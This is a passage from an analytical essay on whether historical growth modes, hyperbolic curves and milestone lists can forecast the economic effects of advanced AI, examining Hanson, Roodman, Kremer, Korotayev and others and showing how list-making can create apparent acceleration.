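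Hanson answered in the comments that his categories were more than an arbitrary list of past events. He understood Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden speed-up in the growth of a mostly self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. Economists have many concepts for such systems, and thousands of researchers have tested them over decades.

This is quite close to Goodman's defence of "green", since it recommends concepts with a long record of use. That record has some value, because an economist who has seen many theories of growth fail will probably avoid mistakes that a newcomer would make. But researchers built the record mostly by studying fairly recent human economies, so it doesn't show that the same concepts work for animals 600 million years ago or for software that designs its own successor.

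Hanson is right that novelty in itself proves very little. Everything is new in some respect, and Yudkowsky also compares AI to an earlier event, the dawn of life. But choosing which respects are relevant takes beliefs about causes, as Yudkowsky rightly argues, so a forecaster who takes an outside view still needs some causal reasoning to decide which data to look at.

Even so, less follows from the shared name than Yudkowsky suggests. A doctor needs some causal knowledge to group patients by infection, but she still has to count how many of them recover. Similarly, events can count as "sudden growth speed-ups" without being similar in size, so a similarity in size would be a real finding. But they do have to be sudden, so someone who has collected only these events can't use them as evidence that the next change will be sudden too. In any case, when Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he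 would be if his series simply stopped, Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

### Four tests of comparability

Whether past events are comparable depends on the question, so a forecaster has to settle the question first. If the question is how much a new technology will speed up world economic growth, the industrial revolution is a sensible standard for judging other candidate events, because it is the best-documented speed-up of that kind.

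A forecaster should be able to measure the same quantity in each case, because a ratio between one event's population and another's complexity is meaningless. Yudkowsky uses examples from the biologist George Williams to show that finding such a quantity is hard across the history of life. Biologists used to say that organisms had become more complex over time, but they had no agreed way to measure complexity. The liver fluke, a parasite, swims to a snail, burrows into it, multiplies there in several forms, then swims to a blade of grass and waits for a sheep to eat it. Its life cycle is far more complicated than a frog's, yet few people would call the fluke more advanced. Population counts can also mislead, as they would with Yudkowsky's wolves.

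Events in the same series should have the same kind of cause. Yudkowsky himself accepts the outside view for problems that are causally similar. It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the cause, because a very exact description fits only one event and a very vague one fits everything. Hanson offers a description between these extremes, in which people use some tools to improve others, and sometimes the chain closes into a loop, so that each tool helps to improve the rest. When the loop is short and its links are strong, he calls the result a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His explanation of farming fits this description reasonably well: people gradually learned more about managing plants and animals until they could live off the land around one place.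 He admits that the causes of both farming and industry are hotly disputed, so a forecaster can't be very sure that they had the same kind of cause.

Events in the same series should also have happened under similar conditions, because one cause can have very different effects in different circumstances. Hanson lists more than a dozen conditions that affect how far the winner of a competition pulls ahead, including how many competitors there are and whether they can copy one another, share technical standards or buy from each other. The first replicator had no competitors, whereas early farmers had neighbours who could copy them. These differences matter for a forecast of growth, and even more for a forecast of whether one AI project could dominate the rest.

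Finally, someone who does not know the forecast should be able to apply the selection rule and produce the same list. A rule such as "world output began to grow many times faster and kept doing so for several doublings" meets this test fairly well if usable figures exist. The rule "changed how search works" meets it less well. Yudkowsky had trouble placing cells and DNA, and he calls the decision about cells a matter of taste, so two careful people could easily produce different lists.

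The table compares four events with the industrial revolution.

| Event | Same quantity? | Same kind of cause? | Similar conditions? | Clear rule? | Series that include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First replicator | No, there was no earlier growth to compare | No, copying with errors | No, it had no rivals | Yes, the first thing to pass on copying errors | Yudkowsky, Panov, Kurzweil |
| Animal brains | No, animals have no economy | No, genetic evolution | No, species can't copy each other's brains | Doubtful, since brains developed by degrees | Hanson |
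| Farming | Roughly, from estimates of world output | Probably, accumulated know-how | Partly, neighbours could copy it slowly | Yes, a jump in the growth rate | Hanson, Modis, Kurzweil |
| Printing | Yes, world output | Yes, accumulated know-how | Mostly | Yes, but there was no jump | Modis's original list, Kurzweil |

The first replicator has the clearest rule of the four but otherwise has almost nothing in common with the industrial revolution. Yudkowsky includes it because it began cumulative search, and Panov and Kurzweil include it because the start of life belongs on any list of the most important events. Neither reason helps to estimate an economic growth rate.

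Hanson adds animal brains to his three jumps in human history, making four. This fourth data point differs from industry in the quantity measured, its cause and its conditions, though a forecaster with only three may be tempted to include it. Yudkowsky leaves animal brains out because what an animal learned died with it. Hanson includes them because he thinks they started a faster mode of growth, so his case depends on whether growth before and after humans appeared can be measured on the same scale.

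Farming is a much better candidate, and Hanson has good reason to group it with industry. Yudkowsky still thinks farming "sets too low a standard" for an innovation on the scale he has in mind. The two judgements are compatible because Hanson is asking how growth rates change, while Yudkowsky is asking how large an event self-improving AI would be.

Printing resembles the industrial revolution at least as closely as farming does. It arrived among traders and craftsmen who could copy one another, and it made knowledge much cheaper to spread, including knowledge of how to make better tools. Modis's original list groups it in one entry with the Renaissance and the scientific method, and Kurzweil pairs it with the experimental method. But printing is missing from Hanson's series, because his next jump came more than three centuries after Gutenberg.

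Omitting printing doesn't matter if a forecaster wants to know how large a jump is once one has begun, because printing did not begin one. But printing belongs in the reference class for forecasting whether a promising new technology will cause a jump at all, since it was such a technology and growth stayed in the same mode for centuries.

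## Growth rates as the common measure

Hanson's series has a clear advantage over the other lists because each entry has a doubling time. Dividing one doubling time by the next gives a speed-up that a forecaster can compare across events. But the speed-ups are only as reliable as the population estimates and the formula used to calculate them, and several quite different formulas fit the same estimates.

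### Two million years in 54 figures

The May 2000 version of Hanson's paper uses 54 estimates of world product, measured by how many people it could have supported at subsistence level. The first is for two million years ago, when our ancestors numbered perhaps ten thousand. The second is half a million people at about 750,000 BCE, and the third is not until 10,000 BCE, so only two estimates cover nearly all of the hunting era. If the population reached four million by the end of that era, it doubled between eight and nine times in two million years, or about once every 230,000 years. The fitted curve gives almost the same doubling time.

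No one recorded output for most of this time. Brad De Long, whose series Hanson adapted, inferred it from population, using a rule that links income per head to the rate of population growth. This is reasonable for people living near subsistence, since better farming mostly led to more people rather than richer ones. But it means the ancient part of the world product series is really population data converted into estimates of output.

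In the modern part, the problem is that standard figures miss much of the gain from new kinds of goods. About three quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. DeLong (1998) therefore "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per head since 1800 by an additional factor of four. Hanson used DeLong's preferred series, so about two of the industrial era's nine or ten doublings come from this adjustment.

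### Joining the modes together

Hanson first added several exponential curves:

W(t) = a₁·2^(t/d₁) + a₂·2^(t/d₂) + …

Here W is world product, each d is a doubling time and each a is a starting size. A term with a short doubling time can start tiny and still overtake the others. Four terms fit the data with an average error of 1.8%. One of them doubles every 58 years and comes between farming and industry. Hanson found this term hard to interpret, and thought it was probably there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

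Roodman points out that the sum, taken literally, also has the odd implication that every later revolution was already under way, in minute amounts, among our ape-like ancestors. A term that doubles every 15 years would have doubled more than 130,000 times since then, so its starting size would begin with a decimal point and about 40,000 zeros. The formula is better understood as a description of the path than as an account of what caused it.

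Hanson's second version replaces the sum with a formula that economists use for things that can partly stand in for each other, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The old mode is x, the new one is y, and the free parameter a sets how abrupt the transition is. With a = 1, C is the plain sum of x and y. A larger a makes the transition more sudden, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. The growth rate of C is always a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with the weight shifting from x to y as y gets larger.

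With this formula Hanson needs only three modes, and the average error falls slightly, to 1.7%. He adds animal brains from a separate source.

| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 | 8.9 |
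| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 140 | over 9.2 by 2000 |

The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. With these values, the weight on farming rises from a tenth to nine tenths in about 2,400 years, which is about 1% of a doubling time under hunting. The weight on industry makes the same rise in about 430 years, or nearly half a doubling time under farming. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

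The growth rate for brains comes from fossils. The mass of the largest animal alive doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together these imply that the largest brain doubled in size about every 34 million years. This rate tracks only the biggest brain on Earth at any time, so it is a poor guide to ordinary animals, and it doesn't measure output.

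The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is also strange, since Hanson says the world economy was actually doubling about every 15 years when he was writing. His preferred version treats the industrial revolution as only half finished, with growth still speeding up. That acceleration has not happened so far. The formula implies that world output should have doubled in about 13 years after 2000, but in Roodman's data it took 19. It would have taken about 16 even if De Long's adjustment for new goods had continued at the same average pace.

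### The forecast and its revisions

Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will resemble an earlier one. In the CES version, this gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, which he calls "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The forecast's precision depends on leaving out the 58-year mode. If that counts as a real mode, the change from farming to industry becomes two smaller jumps, and the next doubling time could be from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's 1998 mailing-list post gave a range of one month to four years. The evidence about the past hardly changed after that post, but joining the curves differently removed the longer doubling times from the forecast.

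Hanson also tested the method by refitting both versions to the data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the arrival of industry at about 2060. He concluded that the method is better at predicting growth rates than dates. But industry was well under way by 1900, so this tested the method only on a jump that had already begun. Nobody has tested whether it can predict a jump beforehand, which forecasting AGI's effects from the series would require.

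In 2008, Hanson presented the forecast to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He forecast that growth would speed up by a factor of between 60 and 250, and that the world economy would double every week to every month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The published range fits the 6.3-year doubling time better.) If the change were as gradual as the industrial revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and could grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

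The date is much less certain. Hanson counts nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten under industry by 2008, so by that standard the next mode was already overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, he expects the next mode around 2075. World output has nearly doubled again since he wrote, without any sign of a new mode. This makes "overdue" a poor guide to timing, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because a series with two or three past lengths allows for a lot of variation.

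In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson calls the brain era, and a possible earlier era in which the universe itself was growing, "very speculative". *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* later starts the series with the growth of genomes instead, which doubled about every half billion years. It is worrying that the first era can change from the universe to genomes without affecting the forecast. The forecast is unaffected because its range of 60 to 250 comes from farming and industry.

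Hanson suggests that a new growth mode exists on a small scale before it takes over, so another way to look for the next mode is to find something small that is already growing fast. People might have spotted industry this way, because the number of scientific journals has doubled every 15 years since about 1750, while the whole economy at first took about a century to double. For the next mode he mentions computer hardware, which had doubled every year or two for decades, though this is still dozens of times slower than a doubling every two weeks.

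### What three speed-ups can predict

Hanson's later, rounded doubling times help illustrate how wide the forecast should be, though the arithmetic here is not his. The doubling times are 30 million years for animal brains, 250,000 for foraging (his newer name for hunting), 1,000 for farming and 15 for industry. Growth therefore sped up by factors of 120, 250 and about 67 in the three transitions.

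Suppose that the logarithms of the speed-ups are independent draws from one normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that describes, for example, people's heights. Logarithms are suitable because they treat a speed-up of ten times and a slowdown of ten times as equally large changes. The natural logarithms are 4.79, 5.52 and 4.20. Their mean m is 4.84 and their standard deviation s, which measures how spread out they are, is 0.66. A 95% prediction interval for the next value is

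m ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of past values and t is a multiplier that allows for how poorly a small sample reveals the true spread. For three values t is 4.30, and the interval runs from 1.55 to 8.13. Converted back from logarithms, this is a speed-up of between about 5 and 3,400. The world economy would then double in anything from a day and a half to three years, with a central estimate of about six weeks.

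This range is far wider than Hanson's range of 60 to 250, which is just the smallest and largest past values. It still has some use, because if the assumptions held, even the slow end would be a bigger change in the growth rate than anyone alive has seen.

Animal brains fail most of the tests of comparability with industry. Without them, only two speed-ups remain, t rises to 12.71, and the interval runs from a slowdown by a factor of 16,000 to a speed-up by a factor of 270 million. The next doubling time could then be anywhere from under two seconds to 240,000 years, a range too wide to be informative. All the apparent precision in the first interval therefore comes from a data point that measures the size of the largest animal brain.

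Adding older eras doesn't help either. Growth sped up by a factor of only about 17 in the step from genomes to animal brains, and including that step widens the first interval to between 1.3 and 4,500.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Neighbouring speed-ups share a doubling time, so an error in that time changes both of them, in opposite directions. If foragers doubled every 125,000 years, for example, the first speed-up would rise from 120 to 240 and the second would fall from 250 to 125. The three speed-ups also belong to a single history. Farming created the dense populations where industry began, so the size of one speed-up may well have affected the size of the next.

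Because the three speed-ups share doubling times, multiplying them together cancels all but the first and last doubling times. The central estimate is therefore always the cube root of 2 million (30 million divided by 15), or about 126. If historians had the doubling times for foraging and farming completely wrong, only the width of the interval would change, though it could change a great deal. *Phase Transitions and AGI*, a Metaculus essay by the forecaster Ege Erdil, notes that the foraging era may have been ten times shorter than Hanson assumes, with a doubling time of about 10,000 years. The speed-ups would then be 3,000, 10 and 67, and the interval would be roughly as wide as it was with only two speed-ups.

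All these intervals also assume that there will be another jump of the same kind. Hanson put the chance that there won't be one at between a quarter and a half, and this uncertainty is separate from the uncertainty about the jump's size.

### One smooth curve and a date in November 2026

The same history also fits models without any separate modes. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the formula as approximately

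N = 215,000/(2026 − t)

where t is the year and N, on this scale, is the population in millions. For 1960 it gives about 3.3 billion people, which is not far off. The formula becomes infinite in 2026, and von Foerster's team gave the date as Friday, 13 November.

They were evidently joking about the day, but the curve fit well. As of early October 2026, the date is a few weeks away and there are a little over eight billion people. The formula was badly wrong long before this. It gives about 36 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than eight billion. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, only eight years after the forecast, and had since fallen by half. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s.

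The curve fits two thousand years of population data very well, but it also fails when extended far into the past. Bellina and colleagues note that von Foerster's team calculated when the population would have been one and got a date nearly 200 billion years ago, even though the universe is less than 14 billion years old.

The economist Michael Kremer gave a reason for the hyperbola in 1993. In the simplest form of his model, output depends on technology A and population p, with a fixed amount of land:

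Y = A·p^α, with α between 0 and 1

Because land is limited, income per head falls as the population grows. Kremer assumes that people have more children whenever income is above subsistence, so the population rises until income is back at that level. Better technology then leads only to more people, and the population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. He also assumes that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, which everyone else can copy. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the population, say g·p, and

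growth rate of p = g·p/(1 − α)

So a population twice as large grows twice as fast, which is the hyperbolic case.

Kremer's second test, which did not depend on the curve, compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age: Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived, and broadly they had. This is better evidence for his mechanism than a good fit to world population, since many mechanisms could produce the same curve. But the sample is small, and Eurasia had other advantages, such as more animals suitable for farming. The model also does little to explain where new methods start. China and India had far more people than Britain, but the industrial revolution began in Britain.

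In Kremer's terms, the 1960 forecast failed because richer families started having fewer children, which broke the loop in which more output led to more people and more people led to more ideas. Machines that could do the work of people might restore the loop, because investors could build more of them as output grew. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* says that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers very effectively. This is a much better reason to expect AGI to speed up growth than the shape of the old curve, because it identifies the part of the loop that AGI would replace. But it is an inside view, and its strength doesn't depend on having figures for 10,000 BCE.

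### Roodman's random paths

Von Foerster's curve did not account for plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Roodman adds random shocks to a hyperbolic model of world product, and each shock affects everything that follows. In one simulated history, an important invention might arrive a thousand years early, and the economy takes off long before it did in reality.

The acceleration in such models comes from technology. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to four. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. Output rises to six times six, or 36, a ninefold increase compared with the fourfold increase in the first generation.

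In Roodman's model, fitted to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the exponent B is 0.55. A value of zero would mean ordinary exponential growth. Actual world product stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated paths. Half of the simulated paths that start from 2019 reach infinity by 2047, and the chance that a path never does is about one in 10^69.

That tiny probability assumes the model is correct, and Roodman shows that it isn't quite. He fitted it to the data before 1820 and simulated what should come next. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and when he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, output was again above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, output has been unusually low compared with the simulations. If the model were right, high and low values would be scattered at random rather than grouped by century. This is evidence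 for Hanson's model, which treats the industrial revolution as a real break.

Hanson also compared the two kinds of curve. His best hyperbola had an average error of 10%, against 1.8% for the sum of exponentials. But the sum has eight adjustable numbers (a starting size and a doubling time for each of four terms) and a hyperbola has only two or three, so we should expect the sum to fit better.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He interprets the infinities in his model as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and thinks it could shoot up, crash or do some of each. This reading is sensible but much less specific than a date.

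### How the singularity date moves

If a hyperbola described a real law of growth, the estimated singularity date should stay roughly the same as new data come in, but it has moved a lot.

| Fit | Quantity | Last data | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster's team | World population | 1958 | 2026 |
| Hanson's rejected hyperbola | World product | 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, with De Long's figures | World product | 2000 | 2022 |
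| Roodman, with his own figures | World product | 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, with his own figures | World product | 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman, population only | World population | 2019 | 2175 |

Roodman's dates are medians. The two rows that use his own figures for world product are the most informative, because they differ only in when the data stop. Adding 19 years of data made the projected date of infinite output 16 years later, so someone who updated the forecast regularly would have seen that date move later almost as fast as time passed.

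Bellina and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two emperors. Charlemagne, with population data up to the year 800, would have projected a singularity 300 years into the future. Napoleon, about a thousand years later, would have projected one 30 years ahead. They take the example from the 1960 paper, where the 300 and 30 years may have been margins of error around 2026. In that case, the emperors' forecasts would have converged on a single date, and the example would support the hyperbola, at least until 1960. The sixteen-year shift in Roodman's results is firmer evidence of the problem.

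The choice of quantity also matters. When Roodman's model is applied to world output per head instead of total output, half of its simulated histories reach infinity by 6600 BCE. He reasonably regards output per head as a poor fit for a single-variable model, but someone who did not already know what happened after 6600 BCE would have found it harder to decide which quantity to use.

Bellina and colleagues model innovation as combining existing things into new ones. If new combinations appear in separate steps, the total grows explosively but is finite on every date. The singularity, a date at which the total becomes infinite, appears only when a continuous curve replaces the steps. Because real inventions arrive in steps, Bellina and colleagues conclude that this date is practically unrelated to any actual limit on growth.

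### Doubts about the ancient figures

Hanson and Roodman both rely on numbers for periods from which hardly any records survive. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) calls the approach behind all six long-run population datasets it considers "educated guess-work". Roodman adopts a widely used set of error ranges of ±1% for the year 2000, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

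Roodman tested whether such errors would matter by shifting all his figures up or down in proportion to their uncertainty, and the explosion date moved by only three or four years. This result is reassuring about errors that all go in the same direction, but less so about errors in the shape of the curve, such as a century of fast growth that historians have averaged into a millennium of slow growth. At least one example is known. Historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each, but Roodman's series has world income per head falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, because he estimates it partly from population.

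In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the data show hyperbolic growth before modern times. When he fitted the population figures up to 1700, he could not rule out an exponent of zero, which would mean steady exponential growth. He thought most of the evidence for hyperbolic growth came from the last few centuries, and that a one-off change from farming to industry would explain that period equally well. He also drew on radiocarbon dates from ancient settlements, which archaeologists use as a rough guide to how many people lived there. Some studies of these dates suggest that populations in different regions rose sharply at about the time intensive farming began, which looks more like a series of breaks than a smooth curve. But he was unsure how far to trust this evidence.

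Roodman replied that much of Garfinkel's criticism applied only if the exponent is one, as in Kremer's case, where the growth rate is strictly proportional to size. Any exponent above zero still leads to a singularity, and Roodman estimated it at 0.55. He accepted that growth may have sped up in bursts.

The evidence that population growth sped up before industry depends heavily on the estimate for 1 CE. Standard estimates put the population at about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 610 million in 1700. It grew about 3.6-fold between 1 CE and 1700, and at that rate it would have grown about 1,800-fold in the previous ten thousand years. The estimates imply only about fortyfold, so growth seems to have sped up well before industry. But if the true figure for 1 CE was 75% higher, which is just within the error range, the population only doubled by 1700. Steady growth at that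 slower rate implies a roughly seventyfold increase over the ten thousand years before 1 CE, which is about what the corrected figures would show. The estimates therefore can't rule out steady growth up to 1700. Even if growth did speed up before then, that would not favour the hyperbola over Hanson's modes. In his model, farming was still a small part of the world economy in 10,000 BCE and took over only about five thousand years later, so he also expects slow growth at first.

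### Whether there are modes at all

Hanson's method assumes that growth within each mode is exponential, but recent work on productivity challenges this. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and finds that it also matches professional forecasts better.

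Linear growth is like a pay rise of £1,000 every year, while exponential growth is like one of 3%. An economy with a productivity of 100 that gains two points a year takes 50 years to double it, then another 100 to double it again. It has no fixed doubling time, so the ratio between the doubling times of two eras depends on when in each era they are measured. This does not directly contradict Hanson, because world product also grows when there are more workers and machines, and his hunting and farming eras were mainly periods of population growth. It is a more serious problem for the industrial mode, where rising productivity accounts for much more of the growth. For the distant past, Philippon suggests a series of straight lines with different slopes, which would keep the breaks between eras but change their sizes.

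Erdil defends the idea of separate phases. He thinks a hyperbola is very hard to reconcile with the roughly constant growth of output per head in the United States over two centuries. He is impressed by how quickly the past transitions happened compared with the pace people were used to, and that each phase lasted for a similar number of doublings. He uses those numbers of doublings to estimate the chance that the present phase will end after each further doubling.

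A reader named Holtz objected that Erdil was extrapolating from just two transitions, whereas Kurzweil at least has dozens of data points for each of his technological trends. Holtz suspected that calling the periods "phases" made them look like products of one underlying law, when they might have little in common. Calling them "epochs" would make the pattern less tempting.

Erdil replied that everyone who forecasts growth needs some model, including people who expect the present rate to continue. Their constant-rate model has a worse record over thousands of years, since growth rates have changed enormously. He didn't think Kurzweil's extra data points helped, because trends in particular technologies are a poor guide to the whole economy. He said he believed in phases less because of the fitted curve than because he knew how industry had spread from country to country.

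Erdil is right that assuming steady growth is also a model, but Holtz's objection still holds. If the phases are believable because of what historians know about how industry spread, the two doubling counts add very little. Coefficient Giving describes a more modest position, which it calls an ignorance perspective. A forecaster can distrust every specific explanation of past growth and still give some probability to another increase in its pace, because the pace has increased greatly over history. This reasoning doesn't depend on a hyperbola or a count of modes, and small errors in the ancient figures hardly affect it, but it doesn't provide a doubling time or a date.

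## Why lists of milestones seem to speed up

A milestone list uses only dates, so it avoids the doubtful population and output figures behind Hanson's growth modes. The gaps between milestones get shorter towards the present, but people choose the milestones, and they may choose recent events more readily than old ones.

### How Modis and Panov made their lists

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains how he compiled the list that Kurzweil later used. He gathered timelines of important events from sources including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar. He acknowledges that they were uneven. He usually counts thirteen timelines, but the chapter also mentions fifteen, of which only twelve were independent. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent him one without dates, so Modis added the dates himself.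 Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor posted online for his class. Only Sagan's timeline ran from the Big Bang to the twentieth century with dates throughout.

Together the timelines contained 302 events. Modis divided the past into periods, using longer ones further back, and counted the events in each. He treated each cluster of events as one "canonical milestone" and averaged the dates. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to a joint entry for the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

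The averaging produced some odd dates. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago, but it belongs to a bunch that Modis dates to 55 million years ago. Some entries also cover much more time than others. The twentieth century has three entries, while a single entry covers the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appeared, and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. The events in that single entry span roughly 200 million years.

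Modis assumed, as he did for his later list, that the milestones were about equally important, on the grounds that each was among the most important events of all. This matters because a count of milestones per century measures the pace of history only if the milestones are similarly important. The assumption seems hard to check, because the list includes both the origin of life and techniques for starting fire, and there is no common scale for comparing them.

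Kurzweil used the list in *The Singularity Is Near*, leaving out the Big Bang. For each event, he plotted the wait until the next one against how long ago the event happened. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present, and he took this as evidence of an approaching singularity. Modis thinks the same data indicate a slowdown.

Panov made his list separately. Korotayev asked both men and reports that neither knew of the other's work. Panov lists twenty "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Several are crises in which one group of organisms lost its dominance to another. For example, early microbes filled the air with oxygen, which poisoned many of their competitors, and mammals took over after the dinosaurs died out.

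### Korotayev's curve

Korotayev fitted a formula to both lists in 2018. He used Panov's measure, the frequency of events per year, and looked for the singularity date that gave the best fit. For the list that Modis compiled and Kurzweil used, the result was

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the year. The formula gives about one milestone per century around 1829, one per thousand years around 29 CE, and one per million years two million years ago. For Panov's list it was

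rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

Both fits look almost perfect, with an R² of 0.999. R² measures how much of the variation in the data a formula accounts for, and 1 would be a perfect fit. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about the lists at first and began to take them seriously only when he found that one simple formula described both. He still has many complaints about which events they include and how they date them.

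Korotayev interprets the singularity date of 2029 as a sign that the pace of change will soon begin to fall, or has already begun to, rather than as the date of a technological explosion. World population stopped following a similar formula decades before von Foerster's date of 2026, and he expects milestones to do the same. He also cites studies that find a long-term slowdown in economic growth and technology. The Russian scholar Akop Nazaretyan, working from similar curves, expects a transition around the middle of this century that will be more profound than the shift to farming or industry.

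Neither forecast comes from the formula. A hyperbola never slows down, so Korotayev has to base his predicted slowdown on population and economic data. Nazaretyan has to assume that an infinite rate represents some very large but finite event. We should first ask whether the curve describes history at all before choosing between them.

### How evenly spaced ages produce the curve

Suppose someone lists events from 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, so that each event is half as old as the one before. The gaps between them are 400, 200 and 100 years. Each gap is half the age of the event that starts it, so the rate, in events per year, is two divided by that event's age.

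The same holds for any fixed ratio. Let a be the age of an event, and suppose that each event is r times as old as the next one. The next event then has age a/r, and the wait is

wait = a − a/r = a × (1 − 1/r)

The rate is one divided by the wait:

rate = r/(r − 1) × 1/a

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(rate) = log(r/(r − 1)) − log(a)

which is a straight line with a slope of −1 on a graph where both axes are logarithmic. This is Korotayev's formula, with age counted back from 2029. His constant of 2.054 corresponds to an r of about 1.95, so each milestone on Modis's list is, on average, about half as old as the one before. Individual steps vary. The first flowering plants are about two thirds as old as the first mammals, for example, while *Homo sapiens* is only a quarter as old as the first stone tools.

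So the curve is another way of showing that the milestones are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of age. Korotayev gives much the same mathematics in an appendix, deriving the hyperbola from Panov's finding that each phase was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before. He regards the regular spacing as a law of evolution, but it could equally be a result of how people make lists.

A list of milestones could seem to speed up even if history did not. In a hypothetical village, exactly one important thing has happened every year for 3,000 years. A local historian with room for only ten events chooses those from 3,000, 1,700, 700, 400, 150, 90, 35, 20, 8 and 5 years ago, so the gaps between them shrink toward the present.

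| Years ago | Wait until the next listed event (years) | Listed events per year | Rate × age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,300 | 0.0008 | 2.3 |
| 1,700 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.7 |
| 700 | 300 | 0.003 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 250 | 0.004 | 1.6 |
| 150 | 60 | 0.017 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 55 | 0.018 | 1.6 |
| 35 | 15 | 0.067 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.083 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.33 | 2.7 |

The rate of listed events rises more than 400-fold, although nothing in the village has changed. The best straight line through the nine points on logarithmic axes has a slope of −1.02 and an R² of 0.99. The last column averages about two, close to Korotayev's constant. If the list went back ten billion years with the same unevenness between steps, R² would be about 0.999.

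R² is so high partly because the points can't vary much. The next event on a list must have happened before the present, so the wait is always shorter than the age, and rate times age is always more than one. The product is rarely much more than one, because two events that are very close together relative to their age are usually combined into one entry. On Modis's list, with ages counted from 2029, it stays between about 1.3 and 3. Because the ages range from decades to billions of years, such a narrow band looks like a line on the graph.

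A village whose history really had sped up could produce the same graph, so we can't tell from the graph alone whether history accelerated or the choice of events made it seem to.

The singularity date has even weaker support. Moving it from 2000 to 2029 changes the age of farming by less than 0.3% and makes no visible difference to the age of the first mammals. Only the last few entries have much effect on the date, so billions of years of evolution are almost no help in choosing between 2029 and 2060.

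### Memory and history books

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests a plausible reason why lists thin out in this way. People, and whole societies, may give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past. A history book might have one chapter on the period from 100 to 200 years ago, one on 200 to 400 years ago and one on 400 to 800 years ago. If each chapter contributes one milestone, the milestones will roughly double in age at each step back, whatever happened in those years.

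Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525. European printing began around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed after another 24. If the gaps kept halving, the next would be 12 years, then 6, then 3 and so on, adding up to 24 years, so the historian would have expected history to converge around 1540. People in 1525 would also have included other recent events that seemed important to them, most of which we have forgotten.

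Schmidhuber's paper includes his own list of this kind. He sets the point of convergence at 2040 and counts back in lifetimes of 80 years, doubling the distance each time. He puts the spread of modern humans out of Africa at 512 lifetimes, or about 41,000 years, before that point; farming at 128 lifetimes; writing at 64; the second industrial revolution at two; and the personal computer and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. He says no date is off by much more than 10%.

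He could choose what to put at each date, so this is less strict than it sounds. The entry for eight lifetimes, around 1400, includes the Mongol Empire, gunpowder, the voyages of exploration, the Renaissance, European printing, the Reformation and the beginning of the Scientific Revolution. With that much to choose from, almost any date would have something important nearby.

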